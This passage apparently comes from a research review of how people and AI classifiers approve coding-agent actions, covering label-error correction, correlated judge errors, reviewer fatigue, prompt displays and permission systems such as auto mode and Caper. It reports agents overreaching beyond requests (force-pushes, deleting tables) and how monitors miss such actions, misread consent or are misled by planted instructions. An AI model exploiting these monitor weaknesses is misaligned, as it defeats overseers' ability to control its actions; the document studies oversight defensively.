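On average, these penalties equal the ones that correct labels would give. If *f* is 0.20 and *d* is 0.01, each refusal counts as about 1.25 "unacceptable" labels and −0.25 "acceptable" ones. The −0.25 cancels the approvals that people mistakenly gave to similar requests.

The other correction changes the cut-off and leaves training mostly unchanged. To approve requests whose chance of being acceptable is above *c*, a developer should approve those that score above *f* + (1 − *d* − *f*)*c*. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial, *c* is about 0.99, and the score cut-off is about 0.982.

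On artificial data, the corrected methods classified more than 88% of items correctly even when 40% of the training labels were wrong. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the error rates on held-out data, but a developer shouldn't tune them on held-out clicks, because an uncorrected model usually predicts those clicks best.

When *f* and *d* each have a single value for the whole log, neither correction changes the order of the scores, so neither can undo a familiarity bias.

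### Different error rates for different groups

An auditor who has estimated *f* and *d* for each group of requests can solve the approval formula for *a* in each group, using *a* = (*q* − *f*)/(1 − *d* − *f*). In the earlier invented example, this gives (0.986 − 0.95)/0.04 = 0.90 for familiar commands and (0.741 − 0.30)/0.45 = 0.98 for unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar commands now rank as safer, which is correct. The method assumes only that the error rates are constant within each group, but it can be very sensitive to small measurement errors.

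| Error in measurement | Estimate of *a*, familiar | Estimate of *a*, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| *q* too low by 0.004 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| *f* too high by 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| *d* too low by 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

For familiar commands, dividing by 0.04 multiplies any error in *q* by 25. If *q* were measured as 0.991 instead of 0.986, the estimate of *a* would be above 1, which is impossible. Errors in *f* are also hard to avoid. If approvers passed 101 of 106 harmful seeded cases, the 95% confidence interval for *f* would run from about 0.89 to 0.98. As *f* rose across that range, the estimate of *a* would fall from 0.96 to 0.60.

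When people approve nearly everything, collecting fresh judgments is better than correcting the clicks. Estimating *a* for familiar commands to within 2 percentage points would take about 83,000 clicks, even if the auditor knew both error rates exactly. Measuring *d* precisely enough would take about 48,000 safe seeded cases. Assessors could reach the same precision by correctly labeling about 860 familiar requests chosen at random.

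Liu and colleagues similarly argue that asking people to compare two answers adds little information when the outcome is nearly certain. A different kind of question may add more. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) study a model in which each answer has an average appeal and a spread around it. Doubling every average and every spread leaves all the preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine these values, but asking whether each answer meets a low standard and a high standard can. In their experiments on real preference data, other AI models supplied these extra labels, so any errors those models made would carry over.

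Some evidence suggests that correcting labels against known answers works with real people. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on a medical image labeling platform. Some participants gave the probability that a white blood cell was cancerous instead of answering yes or no. The researchers used images with known answers to fit a linear adjustment to the log odds of these probabilities, then applied it to the other images. This substantially reduced errors, and image classifiers trained on the adjusted labels did better on new images.

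Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabeled images, probably a much larger share than harmful requests make up in an approval log. A single upward-sloping line also keeps the items in the same order, so an approval system whose errors depend on familiarity would need a separate adjustment for each group.

### Inferring errors from disagreement

When several people judge the same requests, their disagreements give some evidence of who makes mistakes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each observer's error rates for entries in a patient record when nobody knows the true answers. Applied to approvals, the method can start by treating the majority decision as correct and calculating how often each approver disagrees with it. It then estimates the chance that each request is acceptable, giving more weight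 to approvers who seem reliable. It uses those chances to update the error rates, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

The method assumes that approvers err independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose each of five approvers has an overall *f* of 0.20 and *d* of 0.01, and 95% of requests are acceptable. If all five approve a request, the method calculates the odds that it is acceptable as 19 × (0.99/0.20)⁵, or about 56,000 to 1. But if the request looks like routine cleanup and everyone always approves such requests, the five approvals add no evidence. If one in ten of those requests is harmful, the real odds are 9 to 1. If a careful approver does refuse the harmful ones, the method counts those refusals as mistakes and gives that person's later refusals less weight.

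Shared errors can make groups worse than individuals. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, students looked for cancerous cells, which appeared in 10% of the images. Individuals missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote of seven missed even more.

Knowing each approver's error rates doesn't solve the problem either. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which a method that assumes they err independently has the correct error rates but still gives the wrong answer a probability near 1. The paper also proves that adding judges doesn't always help, even if each is better than chance. Its alternative method also models which judges tend to vote together, and it did better than the older methods on three real datasets. *CARE* (2026) similarly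 allows for hidden factors, other than quality, that sway several judges at once. But votes alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

### Panels of AI judges

A developer could replace the human approvers with several AI models from different companies, hoping that they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking wrong answers at random would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

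For approvals, two wrong yes-or-no answers are always the same, so what matters is whether judges err on the same requests. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, a common formula for the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on these questions (70.7% against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another set.

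Human panels seemed about twice as independent, but Kohli's answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, so the comparison can't show whether people share blind spots. The result for AI judges is more reliable because it also held on a task with fixed correct answers.

Newer models share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, on picking the better of two responses. They averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three models count as only about 1.4 independent votes. On a safety dataset, their average accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A majority vote on that dataset was right 68% of the time, so voting didn't help.

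Adding weaker models made the panel more diverse. On the general dataset, a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On the safety dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 71.3% of the time, the highest of the majority votes.

None of these studies asked models to approve an agent's actions, and the correlation could be higher or lower for that task. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find mistakes that judges share, which a developer can do by running the panel on the seeded cases. Adding people to the panel may not help much, since Anthropic's testers and its classifier tended to miss some of the same commands.

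### Learning the bias itself

Estimating error rates group by group becomes impractical when many features affect them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a neural network could learn how people err. The experiment simulated 12 types of people moving around small grids in search of rewards, including a perfect planner, a shortsighted one and one who underestimated the risk of slipping. Half of the types also chose partly at random.

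The network had to learn how each type of person turned goals into moves and then infer the goals behind other moves. In one version, it trained on 7,000 examples that included the person's goals. In the other, it was given no goals but started from the assumption that people plan nearly perfectly. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a program earned by acting on the inferred goals, averaged over six types of people in each column.

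| Method | People who don't choose at random | People who choose partly at random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned bias, some known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Learned bias, no known goals | 87% | 86% |
| Assumed noisy-rational choice | 75% | 85% |
| Assumed perfect planning, calculated exactly | 96% | 48% |

Learning the bias worked better than wrongly assuming noisy-rational choice. But the network could only approximate planning, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this reduced performance more than learning the bias improved it. For the perfect planner, an exact calculation obtained 98% of the reward, while the learned methods obtained about 87%. The table suggests a narrower conclusion, because the exact calculation did far worse when people also chose partly at random, as real approvers probably do.

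A permission click doesn't involve planning a series of moves, so a model of approvers might avoid much of this problem, but it would still need known answers. Without known goals or the starting assumption of near-perfect planning, the network earned less than 3% of the reward. That assumption poorly describes people who approve most harmful commands that look familiar, so a developer would have to rely on seeded cases.

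A developer could train one model to estimate *a* for each request and another to estimate *f* and *d*, combine their estimates using the approval formula, and compare the result with the clicks. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) calls this approach forward correction. Unlike solving the formula backward, it keeps *a* between 0 and 1, but it doesn't add information to uninformative clicks. Many existing methods give each person fixed error rates regardless of the item's features, so they would miss a familiarity bias.

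Recent research suggests several factors to include in such a model. Liu and colleagues describe work that lets a person's reliability vary with the type of question. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that change with a person's condition as they work, which may be relevant to approvers late in a session. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who liked AI less were more accurate at checking its labels because they corrected more of its mistakes.

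More detailed models need more data. The test described earlier, with 424 seeded cases and 20 developers, gives each developer only about five harmful commands that look familiar. Five is too few to estimate each developer's error rate separately, so it is safer to estimate a shared rate and allow small adjustments for each developer. Estimates of label error can also be badly wrong. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) reports that its method sometimes predicted error rates far above the real ones.

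### Choosing what to send for review

A learned approver can refer some requests to a person, but referring only its least confident decisions can leave widely shared mistakes unreviewed. Suppose the model from the invented example receives 500 familiar and 500 unfamiliar requests, and the developer can fully review only half of them.

| Requests sent for full review | Harmful requests reviewed | Harmful requests not reviewed |
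| --- | --- | --- |
| The 500 with the least confident scores (unfamiliar) | 10 | 50 |
| The 500 from the group with more audited harm (familiar) | 50 | 10 |

The reviewers need better evidence than the original approvers had. If they saw the same prompt and approved 95% of harmful familiar commands, they would stop only two or three of the 50.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, analyze when further checks are useful. They prove that a method that treats repeated agreement as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label if the judges share a bias. In some conditions, asking for a new label can reveal the mistake when asking more judges to confirm the existing one can't. Their system jointly tracks whether the label is right and whether a shared bias is present. In simulations where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, this reduced the combined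 cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two separately. The system needs a list of possible biases and estimates of their effects, which a developer would have to get from audits.

Disagreement between judges is still a useful reason to review an item. In Kohli's main test, the panel's majority was wrong on 37% of the items that split the judges. Reviewing every split item would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but that was 68% of all items, and the review would have missed 29 errors on which all nine judges agreed.

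Familiar requests may make up most of an agent's work, and reviewing all of them would remove much of the benefit of automation. The developer can instead divide them into smaller groups, such as test commands and installation commands, and have assessors check a random sample of each. If assessors find no harmful request among 300 from a group, the upper limit on the harmful share is about 1%, low enough to approve the whole group under the earlier penalties. Unaudited groups should go to review by default. An audited group can still contain a smaller one with many more errors, so assessors should keep sampling the requests that the model approves automatically.

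## Asking people fewer and better questions

A developer can try to prevent mistakes by changing which requests reach a person and what the prompt shows, instead of correcting them in the log afterwards. Such changes often make people faster or more confident, but they should be judged by how many unacceptable actions people stop and how many acceptable ones they refuse.

### Fewer requests

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who tires. A language model gave 125 coding-agent actions a risk score, and the system asked the reviewer about those above a cut-off and ran the rest. The reviewer catches every harmful action for the first *C* reviews, after which reliability falls by 2 percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. After *n* reviews it is

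max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to ask about | Harmful actions passed at that share | Harmful actions passed when asking about all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything is worse in every row. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so the simulation shows what would happen if people tired this way.

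The best share of actions to send to a reviewer also depends on the test set. Turan labeled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so a perfect risk score would send 66% of them to the reviewer. If 1% of an agent's requests were harmful, the best share could be far lower.

The benefit of asking less often depends on choosing well which requests to drop. Even a tired reviewer in this model catches a fifth of harmful actions, so every extra review helps a little. With a capacity of 25 and harmful actions spread evenly through the queue, asking about all 125 requests would let about 52% of harmful actions pass, while asking about a random 80 would let about 59% pass. If the risk score misses the same familiar-looking commands as people do, asking less often removes the little protection reviewers gave against them.

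The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also optimistic. If real approvers are like Anthropic's testers early in a session, they would still approve about 83% of dangerous commands when fresh.

Turan also reports that three reviewers, all characters played by a language model, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. One character called 87 actions safe and another called 45 safe. Because the reviewers weren't people, the result is weak evidence of how much people disagree.

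In Yan's experiment, which did involve people, automatic review reduced the number of prompts but didn't make participants stricter. User-written standing rules blocked even less overreach. The experiment doesn't refute Turan's model, because even the full set of 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but it shows that fewer prompts don't always lead to more careful answers.

An organization can measure its reviewers' limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests judging past cases again with enough time and resources, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under their normal load. It also recommends setting a maximum load, and pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the queue grows too long.

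### Better displays

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work using its usual display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent had guessed the youth price. When the agent guessed the price, only half of the participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

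The next study compared three shorter displays. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

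For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full list of steps. Each participant judged answers with both the original and the new display. The counts in this table were calculated from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
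| Average time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display did not prevent any false acceptances. It made people faster at recognizing errors and more confident when they missed one, but all of these differences are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The checklist relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Many participants also used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

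Hossain and colleagues tested a prompt that spelled out an action's combined effect, using facts from a separate record of what the agent had done. People approved far fewer unsafe requests with this prompt than with a conventional one, mostly because it gave them more information. Compared with a plain log of the same facts, it reduced approvals of unsafe requests by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

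The improvement over the log was similar for two kinds of violation. Approvals fell from 25% to 17.5% when the problem was visible in the request itself, and from 36% to 27.5% when it depended on earlier steps, so the gap between the two stayed at about 10 points. For violations that spanned several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 with either display.

Better prompts also take longer to answer. The median decision took 33 seconds with the combined-effect prompt and 16 with the conventional one. At that pace, a person could answer about 18 combined-effect prompts in ten minutes, or 37 conventional ones, so a developer who adds information to prompts may also need to send fewer of them.

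Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone, which would help approvers judge how serious a mistake would be. Their suggestion comes from a survey and interviews, not from a test of such prompts.

### When people know what the model thinks

Approvers may see an AI system's recommendation before they decide. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of helping people judge a model they knew was right most of the time.

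In one study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language). They gave an answer, questioned an older OpenAI model, then answered again. The model's answers were right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it.

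Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, and the planned test found no reliable benefit. However, those who read both arguments moved less toward the model's answer and were right more often when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Participants who read both arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities overall, probably because trusting a model that is right 75% of the time usually leads to the right answer.

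Participants reached the right answer 72 times when the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer, or both. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that is wrong but consistent. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

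The other study gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question they stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and updated their estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

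The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of questions correctly, and people without it answered 74%. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). In the second wave of 39, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did not reliably differ. The lists may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert to something useful.

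Online research made participants in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think people took support for any part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. An approver could make the same mistake by checking that a file exists and then trusting the agent's claim that nobody needs it.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the model's answer helps, but if hiding it makes people's mistakes less alike, a majority vote would correct more of them.

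### Keeping people's attention

Changing the look of warnings has the best evidence of a lasting effect. In the three-week Android experiment described earlier, changing their look prevented about two thirds of the decline in refusals of forbidden apps. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts longer than three weeks.

Interrupting people can also help them notice a problem. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested three kinds of warning on 303 people who used AI agents that an attacker had manipulated. The share who noticed anything unusual was 8.6% with a notice at the start, 20.0% with a reminder beside every reply, and 25.0% with an alert that stopped them when the agent's output looked suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so these rates are uncertain. Each participant did only one session of about 40 minutes, which is too short to show whether people would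 get used to the alerts.

The alert helped most on tasks that were easy to check. Compared with the opening notice, it raised the share of people who noticed a problem from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter, but only from 9.3% to 15% for email. The average rate rose, but the differences between tasks grew. People who saw reminders or alerts and still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, and some said the warnings had made them feel protected.

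A forced delay, such as an approve button that stays inactive for a few seconds, gives people time to read. The delay can't help if the prompt doesn't contain the answer, as with `npm test`. Extra time can also strengthen a wrong belief, as the freelancers' 20 minutes of research showed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. The log then contains an independent judgment, which a developer can use to train a learned approver without copying the AI's mistakes. But recording a view first may not protect the final decision. In both of Recchia and colleagues' main experiments, everyone judged first, and participants still moved toward wrong answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that skipped the initial judgment, so judging first may have reduced the problem without removing it.

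Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, and reviewing related actions together, but give no figures for how many errors these prevent. They cite early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between remedies.

Some airport X-ray systems insert images of weapons into pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert. An approval system can similarly insert harmful test cases among real requests and tell people afterwards which ones they missed. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to evaluate performance.

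Seeded cases give an inattentive approver a reason to read, but they may only lower the threshold for refusing in someone who already reads every prompt. After adjusting fully to one harmful seeded case per 100 prompts, the attentive approver from the earlier calculation would catch about 85% of harmful requests instead of 44%, but would also refuse about 17% of harmless requests instead of 1.6%. With the same penalties as before (100 points for a false approval, 1 for a false denial), their total penalty on 1,000 real requests would rise from about 72 points to about 185. Seeding at that rate makes sense for an attentive approver only if a false approval is much more than 100 times as bad as a false denial.

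Public evidence about human reviewers is missing even where the stakes are high. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and that nobody has publicly shared a test of the people who review what AI monitors escalate.

### Letting the agent learn when to ask

An agent could also learn which actions to ask about. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a two-player game. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person chooses whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

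The main guarantee requires a *potential game*, in which a shared quantity Φ captures how each player's own choices affect their results. The total reward each player can expect is then

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's behavior,

person's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's behavior.

Suppose the agent does better by acting without asking in some situation, while the person's behavior stays the same. The agent's whole gain then comes from a rise in Φ, which benefits the person equally. Overman and Bayati also assume that being asked less often never lowers the person's separate term. Under these conditions, extra autonomy that benefits the agent can't harm the person.

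One way to meet both conditions is to give the players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if any way of playing avoids all unsafe actions, then there is a safe one with the lowest oversight penalty, and neither player can lower that penalty alone while staying safe. Another theorem limits the harm to the agent's original task. If each correction reduces expected future reward by at most *ε*, the total loss is at most *ε*/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the current one. At *γ* = 0.99, the limit is 100*ε*.

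These guarantees are about the designer's reward, so someone must already be able to specify which actions are unsafe. By design, the person in the model also cannot stop an agent that doesn't ask.

Most importantly for approval systems, the experiments were designed so that oversight always works. In a small grid world, the simulated person always replaced a dangerous move with a safe one, and training reduced violations from about 15% to zero. In a test based on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, a language model played the role of the person, and the next step was always safe when the agent asked and the person oversaw. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones.

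Real approvers' mistakes could teach the agent to ask about the wrong things. Using the grid world's penalties, an unsafe action costs 50 points, and asking and overseeing cost 0.1 each. Asking is then worthwhile when

50 × (chance of harm) × (chance that the person stops it) > 0.2.

In the earlier invented example, 10% of familiar commands are harmful and people stop 5% of those, so asking saves 0.25 points on average. For unfamiliar commands, 2% are harmful and people stop 70% of those, so asking saves 0.70 points. If the combined penalty for asking and overseeing rose to 0.5 points, the agent would stop asking about familiar commands, even though they are more often harmful. Asking people rarely helps with those commands, but without it they would run with no check at all.

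### Reducing the pattern or only the average

A remedy can prevent many errors but still leave a learned approver ranking commands in the wrong order. The table applies several changes to the same invented example.

| Change in people's errors | Learned score, familiar | Learned score, unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.986 | 0.741 |
| All error rates halved | 0.943 | 0.861 |
| False approvals of familiar commands cut from 95% to 30% | 0.921 | 0.741 |
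| False denials of unfamiliar commands cut from 25% to 1% | 0.986 | 0.976 |
| Both cuts | 0.921 | 0.976 |

Only the last row shows the correct ranking, in which unfamiliar commands are safer. Halving every error doesn't produce that ranking, and neither does fixing just one side of the problem. Remedies that make people warier of everything, such as frequent seeded cases, may increase false denials of strange-looking commands.

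Changing the look of warnings reduced the decline in refusals over time, but the experiment didn't compare familiar and unfamiliar requests. Reading arguments for both answers made people less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, if that unplanned finding holds up. The combined-effect prompt lowered the average without clearly narrowing the gap between kinds of violation, and alerts that interrupted people widened the gap between tasks.

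A prompt that shows what a command does could reduce both errors in the table, because people would no longer have to judge by how familiar the text looks. Hossain and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless, strange-looking commands separately, so their study can't confirm this. A developer can test it by running the four groups of seeded cases with the old and new prompts.

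## Judging actions by written rules and observed effects

A developer can write rules for what an agent may do and have a model apply them, or can run each action in an isolated copy of the system and judge what it changed. Neither method needs a log of past approval decisions, so neither copies the mistakes in one, but both make other mistakes.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode applies written rules in up to three steps, which Anthropic describes in its 2026 engineering report.

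The first step is an allow list. Read-only tools, such as file search, run immediately, and so does anything that matches a narrow rule the user has saved. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows `python` followed by anything. In the second step, the software lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

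The classifier starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter passes an action, the action runs. Otherwise the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. After a refusal, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

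The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes the output because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. A version that also received the explanations and output did worse on a test set of overreaching actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

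| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The ordinary actions came from Anthropic employees' sessions. The 52 overreaching actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure is about 9% to 30%.

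The reasoning stage cuts false denials by 8.1 percentage points but raises false approvals by 10.4, so whether it is worth having depends on how common unacceptable actions are. If a false approval is 100 times as bad as a false denial, the fast filter alone does better whenever more than about 0.8% of actions are unacceptable. A false denial in auto mode usually leads to one retry, so the real ratio may be higher than 100 and the threshold lower.

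### Misread consent

The filter had flagged about six in ten of the missed overreaching actions, but the reasoning stage then released them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history. In other misses, it treated one earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the next.

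False approvals are a systematic error because they are more likely when the conversation contains something that looks like permission. An auditor who tests only isolated commands won't find this error, so the seeded cases need to include vague requests and earlier approvals.

Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The rules have since become stricter about what counts as consent. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a user's message can clear most blocked actions only if it describes the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does. A few rules, such as the one against leaking data, apply whatever the user says. Anthropic hasn't reported how often the classifier misreads consent under the new wording.

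When a user overrules the reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, the approval covers only one retry of the exact action it had refused, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. The reviewer also checks the retry and can refuse it again.

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell valid permission from something that resembles it. They kept the action fixed and changed only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee's delegated authority is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Each scenario has two allowed and two forbidden versions, so a model that always gives the same answer gets half of them wrong.

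Two of the eight configurations tested were right on all 160 test cases. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden actions and refused between 8 and 15 of the 80 lawful ones. The worst, which checks for fixed categories of harmful content and ignores the written policy, allowed 72 forbidden actions. Misreading consent is therefore avoidable, but the scenarios spell out who granted what, which people rarely do when they ask an agent to tidy something up.

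Requiring a second model to agree can block many lawful requests. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control systems, the best model made one false approval. Adding OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard as a second approver removed that error but blocked 171 lawful requests. Jing and colleagues also found that formatting failures can cause a high block rate. When they asked a small model for a structured justification, at least 117 of its 160 answers in every run were unusable, and the software blocked the action each time. An audit should count such failures separately from refusals.

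### Later versions of the reviewers

Anthropic strengthened auto mode during 2026 with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that on previously unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% doesn't replace the 17%, which came from 52 real actions that were not deliberately malicious. The 11% that auto mode missed in the experiment with 1,053 testers isn't comparable either, because those commands were clearly dangerous.

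Some of the changes supply facts that the classifier used to lack. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for any and shows the classifier the result. When a fact is unavailable, the rules may call for a refusal. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the example of a command that deletes a whole folder whose name appeared only in earlier command output. The classifier never receives that output, so it blocks the deletion until someone states the exact path.

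Codex's reviewer starts with more information. It receives command output as well as the user's messages, and it can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely does. This access also means that hostile text in a file can reach it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run outside code or send data away. Their testers still found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

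Vague requests remain difficult to judge. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk. The classifier blocked 29.7% of the unsafe actions that reached it and 31.9% of the safe ones, so its decisions didn't distinguish between them. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and don't regard the result as contradicting Anthropic's 17% figure.

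### Running the command first

A rule about deleting source code doesn't help if the approver can't tell that a command will delete it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs each shell command before deciding whether to allow it.

Caper saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works. It then runs the agent's command there with the network disconnected and holds back the output. It extracts a short effects report from a record of everything the command did. The report lists changed files, attempts to connect to the network, output, and any reads of passwords or other protected data, and it shows what changed inside small text files. A separate model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. If it refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and tells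 the agent why.

In one task, a user asked for a database migration, and the project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's approver blocked it after seeing a report that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration. Caper adds about half a second to an allowed command and a second and a half to a blocked one.

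### The safe-twin test

An approver that refuses everything catches every harmful command, so a high catch rate alone wouldn't show that Caper recognizes harm. Wu and colleagues therefore gave each of their 102 dangerous tasks a *safe twin*. The twin has the same request, command and files, except that the program the command runs does no damage, so any refusal of a twin is a false denial.

An approver that never learns what the program does gets the same input for both members of a pair. However strict it is, it will block both equally often on average, so its sensitivity, *d*′, is zero. Existing systems come very close to this.

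| Approver | Harmful commands blocked | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based command checker | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard, a model that scores risk | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

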